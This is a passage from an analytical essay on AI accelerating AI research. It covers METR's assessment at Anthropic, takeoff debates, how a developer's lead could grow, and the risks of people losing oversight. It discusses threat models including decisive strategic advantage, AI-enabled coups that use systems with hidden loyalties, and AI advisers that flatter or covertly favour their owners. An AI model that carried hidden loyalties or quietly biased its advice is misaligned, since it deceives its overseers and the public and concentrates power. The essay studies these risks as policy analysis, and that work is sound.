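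Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimated how strongly AI progress now speeds up AI research. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, and its staff had reported being four times as productive with AI. That works out at 9% a point, about three-fifths of the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

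But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI tools gave researchers little or no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous research, which is one reason they avoid it as a technical term.

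### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

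METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably mattered more at the start. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing an earlier jump, which came with Claude Mythos Preview, to human research done without much help from AI.

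The twofold figure warrants caution for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR studied only one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5 on Epoch's index, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold. But METR regarded these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, and employees feeling 12 times as productive does not mean the company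 is moving 12 times as fast.

Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree.

AI seems to be speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. Whether the speed-up will keep growing is much less clear, since a very good tool could also produce a one-off doubling. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Forecasters had expected less. In August 2025, METR asked experts and expert forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which counts software efficiency as well as chips, would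 triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters.

### One developer or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began debating in late 2008 whether an intelligence explosion would be local, and their exchanges are collected in a book by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala. Yudkowsky thought that one project could find the right algorithms, start improving its own system and leave everyone else behind with little outside help. He based this partly on human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had enormous consequences. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which no single project could produce alone. Projects would buy, sell and copy these innovations, so the whole economy would speed up together.

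Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took a position closer to Hanson's in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, people will have built slightly worse ones that transform it more slowly, and competitors will already be using them everywhere. He expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so on his view an obvious economic boom should come before any intelligence explosion.

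*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* traces the two sides' disagreement to whether self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. Self-improvement gives one project control only if it is. If a project could progress faster by trading with others, an AI that worked on its own code in isolation would fall behind one that took part in the economy.

So far each side has been partly right. Frontier AI has needed huge numbers of chips and a great deal of money, which developers get from the rest of the economy. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. This looks nothing like a small team working in secret, but only a few companies can afford to take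 part, and they have the best systems before anyone else does.

The Indian Express reports that the speed-up METR measured came from three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR still described all three as unreleased in its early November report, so Anthropic had by then kept the oldest to itself for at least three months. OpenAI's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February to about $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) noticed that most of this rise came after late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

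The delay also affects what outsiders believe. Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, but METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

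Developers can also run far more AI than their customers can. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. If that happens, a company might sell its best model to the public and still get much more research out of it than anyone else.

### How a short lead becomes a long one

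At ten times the normal speed of progress, a developer with a six-month lead is five years of ordinary progress ahead. At the twofold speed that METR found, the same lead equals one year of ordinary progress.

How long such a lead would last depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose AI makes one developer's research ten times faster, a rival reaches the same point six months later, and software runs out of improvements after ten years' worth of progress at the old speed. The table measures progress in years at that old speed, starting from the point where research speeds up.

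| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The rival's progress never slows, and it catches up completely after 18 months, but for six months in the middle of that period it is five years behind. The gap would last longer if software had more room to improve, or if the rival had fewer chips and so sped up less.

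Imitation would shorten the lead. A rival that knows something is possible can skip the dead ends, even without being told how it works. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one with open weights about four months later. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions are a sensible safety precaution, but they also protect Anthropic's lead.

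A four-month delay is short at today's pace of research. If research went ten times faster, the same delay would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, unless imitation sped up as well. Rivals could use their own AI systems to help work out what the leader had done, but those systems would be weaker than the leader's.

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap with the leader overnight, because the weights are just a very large file. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and would have to steal again when the leader built its next model.

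Competition between developers probably does more than theft to limit any one company's lead. The encryption flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic found separately suggest that neither company is far ahead. If several companies start accelerating rapidly within weeks of one another, they might stay fairly close together while pulling further ahead of everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues, however, warn that even small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in capability and power.

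Developers also have good reasons to sell access. They have investors to satisfy and chips to pay for, and a model that nobody outside can use brings in no revenue. But chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. If an hour of computing could either earn $10 from customers or produce research worth $30 to the company, the company would do better to use it for research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This is only a hint that the balance is shifting toward internal use, because the share may have started very low.

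A leader could also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier laboratories to do so, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A joint slowdown would reduce the advantage of each month of lead, but METR's findings, published less than two months later, give reason to doubt that one had begun.

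### What a lead would be worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most extreme answer: a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought this was likely if the takeoff was very fast, because one project could complete its takeoff before any competitor had begun its own.

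Past leads in military technology have rarely given one country control over the rest of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world or stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and it would have needed soldiers and officials willing to carry out a plan for world domination. An AI system that could design weapons, run factories and direct troops might remove both limits, but those abilities go well beyond speeding up software research.

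Taking over one country would require much less. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse, and that AI could replace them. A head of state might have AI systems built to obey no one else, someone at a developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later uses, or a small group might have sole access to the best AI for planning and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that very fast progress could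 bring.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two best models on the US government's orders. This is some evidence that a government would have more power than an AI company during an intelligence explosion. It eases the worry that a company will overpower its government more than the worry about what a government could do with a company's AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the assumption that capability brings power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products. They argue that products can spread no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change, and expect the largest economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. A laboratory with an extraordinary model would still have to wait for hospitals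 to approve it, companies to reorganise around it and courts to decide who is liable for its mistakes.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Institutions can also hold back the developers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year.

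But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies least to the developers' own research. A laboratory needs no regulator's approval to let its coding agents work on the next model, and its staff already know how to use them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would advance quickly in software, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while most of the economy changed slowly. A narrow lead might bring its owner little extra wealth at first, but it could still bring power, because the owner could use AI to break into computer systems without waiting for the victims to adopt it.

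Slow institutions can also make the danger worse. If a few people could use AI years ahead of what courts, regulators and legislatures had, the slowness that protects ordinary jobs would also delay any response to misuse.

### How the premises combine in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which all four premises hold. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to build the next and keeps the best ones internal. China steals the weights of one model in February 2027, but has fewer chips to run it on. By September 2027, China's leading company is about two months behind OpenBrain, and AI is speeding up research progress about 50-fold.

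| Date in the scenario | Speed of software research | What a two-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | 3 months |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 8 months |
| September 2027 | about 50 times | about 8 years |

China's company makes no mistakes in the last six months covered by the table. In most industries, a two-month delay would hardly matter. The American government and OpenBrain's leaders must then choose between continuing to race and slowing down to make their AI safe. In both endings, the outcome depends on a handful of people and AI systems, while nearly everyone else knows little about what is happening.

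Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is indirect, because the scenario gives the speed of software research, while METR measured how fast models improve. If software and extra computing power had each supplied half of earlier progress, software research would have to go three times as fast to double the total without faster growth in computing power. That is the scenario's figure for January 2027. If software had supplied nearly all of the earlier progress, a twofold speed-up would be enough, and Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. The scenario's most important events, including the theft and the jump to 50-fold speed, are still to come.

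The largest difference so far between AI 2027 and reality is that the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, has no close American rival, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have been making similar discoveries at about the same time. Both also sell models that most of the world can use. Companies may also find it hard to go from twofold to fiftyfold if large experiments turn out to be essential.

The argument therefore depends most on the premise that everyone else fails to catch up. METR's findings support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, and a few developers clearly have the best systems first. But this would produce only a modest gap if rivals and customers were never more than a few weeks behind. The value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts, since an attacker might need only days, while a company trying to dominate an industry would need years.

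Comparing the speed of progress with the length of delays should show whether this premise is becoming more or less true. If progress doubles in speed but the delays before public release and before rivals match a new model shrink by less than half, the leaders' lead in capability is growing, even though both delays are getting shorter.

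## Whether people could follow an intelligence explosion

Even if no developer pulled far ahead of its rivals during an intelligence explosion, most people might not understand what was happening in time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI could produce a hundred years' worth of discoveries in ten years or less, while people go on thinking, arguing and voting at their usual speed.

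### A century in ten years

To show what a century of change in a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the 100 years from the start of 1925 compressed into ten. An event from the start of 1945 would then happen at the start of 1927.

| Event | Real date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | May 1926 |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 1927 |
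| Cuban Missile Crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
| First people on the moon | July 1969 | June 1929 |

On this calendar, Americans would have voted for a president only once between the discovery of fission and the moon landing. During his full term, from March 1925 to March 1929, Calvin Coolidge would have had to deal with the Wall Street Crash, the Second World War, the missile crisis and the first American combat troops in Vietnam.

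The missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

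If people also thought and talked ten times faster, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people would not speed up, so they offer another version of the story, in which technology advances at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The 31-hour crisis probably exaggerates the problem. Faster research does not make ships sail ten times faster, and the two governments might still have taken 13 days to negotiate. The more serious loss would be the time between crises. By 1962, governments had lived with nuclear weapons for 17 years, long enough to develop theories of deterrence and learn something about each other's intentions. On the compressed calendar, they would have had 21 months.

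Rules can also limit how quickly a decision is made. In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer vaccine against COVID-19 almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would span ten months' worth of progress at today's pace.

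### How much research a century takes

Whether an intelligence explosion could happen depends on how much research AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that AI's total research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the number of AI systems that a given set of chips could run was growing tenfold and the supply of chips for running them 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI's growth barely affects the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's effort.

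More research does not speed up progress in proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from economics:

speed of progress ∝ S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort and A is the level of technology. To make progress ten times faster straight away, S has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, S then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore takes about 620 times as much research effort by the end as before the speed-up.

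That assumes research needs only thinking. If laboratories and equipment did not grow, then under the same model research would require roughly 7,000 times as much thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000 times. Their conservative forecast is that AI research effort would grow fivefold a year in the decade after it matched human effort, or about ten million-fold in total. Because this is far more than 10,000-fold, they consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down.

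The conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the formula. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do because the remaining work is waiting for experiments. With this formula, making progress ten times as fast takes about 160,000 times as much research effort, rather than 22 times as much. Ten million times as much effort makes progress only 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a compressed century is no longer clear under this formula.

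Nobody has data on research effort growing a thousandfold in a decade, so researchers cannot tell from past growth which formula is right. It is safer to expect very uneven progress. Mathematics and software need few physical experiments, so they could speed up much more than drug trials or particle physics. Mathematicians have already received hundreds of AI manuscripts in one day. People could therefore struggle to follow a few fields long before technology as a whole advances ten times faster.

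### Decisions that can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that people would have to make important decisions with less time and less understanding, and would make more serious mistakes. This is plausible, but more time doesn't guarantee a good decision. European governments had about five weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, and still went to war. Many discoveries also need no quick decision. For example, a new theorem about prime numbers can go unused for years without causing harm.

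Some choices can wait until better advice is available. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send spacecraft to colonize other star systems for now, which would leave time to work out fair rules. But a decision can wait only if nobody can settle it by acting first. If a government postpones its rules on AI-controlled weapons, its army may buy the weapons before the rules exist.

Other choices are easier to make in advance. Suppose two countries each think they might win the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both countries have a reason to agree now that the winner will share. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are hard to make credible, since the winner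 could break them.

Preparation also has to start early because people take time to train and replace. A minister appointed this year may still be in office during an intelligence explosion, and may know only what they learned before it began. But nobody in 1925, 13 years before the discovery of fission, could have written sensible rules for nuclear weapons, so preparing procedures is probably more useful than preparing detailed answers. A legislature could decide now who may use emergency powers, and make those powers expire unless it renews them.

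### Relying on AI advisers

People would probably hand many of the remaining decisions to AI systems or make them on AI advice. Leaders already rely on others to understand much of what they decide. To an untrained eye, the spy-plane photographs of the Cuban missile sites showed little more than cleared ground, so Kennedy had to trust the analysts who interpreted them. Like Hardwig's patient, he could trust them rationally because they had a track record and other experts could check their work.

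An AI adviser can quickly build a track record on questions that are soon settled, such as next month's inflation figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned this way could carry over to harder subjects. But it may take 20 years to learn whether a treaty prevented a war. By then the adviser will no longer be in use, and even a year-old record may come from a model several generations older than the one giving the advice. An official would have to assume that the new model is as reliable as the old one on questions that neither has been tested on.

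Asking a second adviser helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If they learned from the same data and share blind spots, both could be wrong in close to 10% of cases, and their agreement would be little more reliable than one adviser's answer.

People also choose whom to listen to. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, politicians select their human advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. They could go further with AI and pick a model that flatters them. Even a better adviser would not necessarily help, since the weaker entrepreneurs in the Kenyan trial lost money by choosing badly among an AI's suggestions.

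Access to AI advisers could also be unequal. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. A government in that position might have to regulate a company whose staff had much better advice. If only one side in a lawsuit or trade negotiation had a superintelligent adviser, the other side might lose without understanding how.

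The adviser's owner might also influence what it recommends. Suppose an adviser recommends its owner's preferred option in 55% of evenly balanced cases instead of 50%. An official who sees ten such cases has almost no chance of noticing, but across 10,000 cases this bias would change about 500 recommendations. Auditors who could ask the adviser thousands of test questions would detect the bias easily, so regular outside testing would protect officials better than their own vigilance.

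MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance on rules for how AI systems should behave in unusual, high-stakes cases, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. If developers published these rules, outsiders could test whether AI advisers follow them. The rules could also stop an adviser from serving a leader's private interests at the public's expense.

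### Minds that people cannot follow

Advice from AI systems would be hardest to judge if the systems understood things that no human could. Developers could narrow the gap between well-informed insiders and everyone else by telling people more, but that is a different problem. If AI systems did research too quickly for their developers to follow, even insiders might understand little more than the public does, though they would still control the chips.

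The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that people as they are now could not catch up with superhuman minds. He wrote that science-fiction writers had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now saw "an opaque wall across the future" much closer. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

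Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind thinks as a human does, only faster. He doubted that speed was the main concern, because a dog's mind could run for a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. A "strongly" superhuman mind would be qualitatively better than a human mind, as a human mind is better than a dog's. *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) relays a message in which Vinge argued that people had absorbed earlier changes because human minds are flexible, but expected the next change to be more like the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a goldfish.

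The best reply to the goldfish comparison is that a goldfish has no abstract ideas, so nobody can explain anything to it. People have language and mathematics, which let them reason about things they cannot picture, such as a space with ten dimensions. Groups of people also build and run systems that no single member understands. People can often predict what a mind will achieve without following its thoughts, as when a beginner expects a chess champion to win without knowing which moves the champion will make. If people could know nothing about a world with superhuman minds, they would also have no reason to prefer one way of creating those minds to another.

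Critics raised such objections in 1998, in a discussion that Hanson organised. Vinge answered with a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This is much easier to defend, and speed alone might be enough to make it true. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 114 years' worth of human thinking in an hour. Even if it could explain each of its ideas clearly, nobody would have time to hear more than a few of them. And if an idea takes a year to learn, an official who has to make a decision within a week can't learn it in time to use it.

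Vinge hoped that people could take part in the change by using networks and computer interfaces to amplify their intelligence. But an early reader of his essay warned that this could create "a rather sinister elite". If only some people could afford the enhancements, or were willing to have them, those people would narrow the gap between themselves and AI but open a new one between themselves and everyone else.

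### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose control of events gradually, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage, and votes and boycotts might count for less too.

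Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Redistributing the wealth that AI produces would keep people fed and housed, but it would also make them dependent on a state that relied less on them.

The people in charge could lose influence as well. A minister with eight hours a day can spend 48 minutes on each of ten decisions, but less than five on each of 100. As decisions multiply, she will approve more of her AI adviser's recommendations without studying them. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. If the adviser is usually right, each choice to rely on it is sensible. But after some years, nobody in the ministry may be able to explain its policies, and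 officials may need more AI to review them.

Competition would make it hard to keep humans in charge of decisions, because a firm or country that insisted on their slower judgment could fall behind one that did not. People might also fail to notice that they had less and less say over where the economy was going, because incomes could rise and public services improve at the same time.

The theory probably puts too much weight on people's usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence in most rich democracies because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway still taxes its citizens. Neither example settles the question,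 because nobody has yet seen a state that needs hardly anyone's labour.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they think AI will do, so the expectation of superhuman AI could cause major social conflict before any such system exists. Similarly, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

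Jedlička is right that people resist. Local opposition stopped data centre projects this year. But his criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether governments and culture could hold back AI's economic effects, though they think such efforts could backfire. Resistance also requires people to notice what they are losing, and residents who would notice a data centre cannot see a minister approving recommendations unread. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so late opposition may have much less effect.

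### Letting outsiders see inside

Developers could help people keep up by disclosing what their unreleased systems can do and by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In 2026 Anthropic did some of both, through its August risk report and METR's assessment. METR's estimate of the speed-up in AI research was higher and more recent than the company's, so even careful readers who had only Anthropic's own documents would have had a somewhat outdated picture.

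METR's researchers saw the evidence, which met Hardwig's requirement that someone in the chain of trust have it. But because of Anthropic's redactions, other experts could not check all of METR's reasoning, and readers had to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's reasons for redacting.

A developer could limit the harm from redactions by disclosing results and redacting methods. The public needs to know roughly how capable the best internal system is, when staff began using it and how fast the next one is improving, but not the training techniques that would help a rival catch up or the details of an encryption flaw. Disclosing even a date and a test score would help rivals a little, but much less than describing how the model works.

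Outside evaluation may also be too slow. METR found that progress was twice as fast as before, so the 11 weeks its assessment took contained about five months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If progress were ten times as fast, those weeks would contain more than two years' worth, and the company would no longer match the report's description. Evaluators would then need permanent access and the right to publish short, frequent updates.

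MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance looks modest, people may never agree that anything serious has begun. They suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would be hard to measure. Anthropic might already have passed such a trigger, going by its staff's reports of their own productivity, but METR's much lower estimate of the speed-up suggests otherwise. A useful trigger would need a precise test and an evaluator with enough access to apply it. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures for the wider economy, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

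The public could also use AI to understand AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose tools that check claims and arguments, make forecasts, and tutor politicians on important issues. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which claims were false. During an intelligence explosion, many important claims would be new, and a system that can correct false beliefs might also be able to spread them. People would have more reason to rely on such tools if they had already used them for years on questions whose answers they could check.
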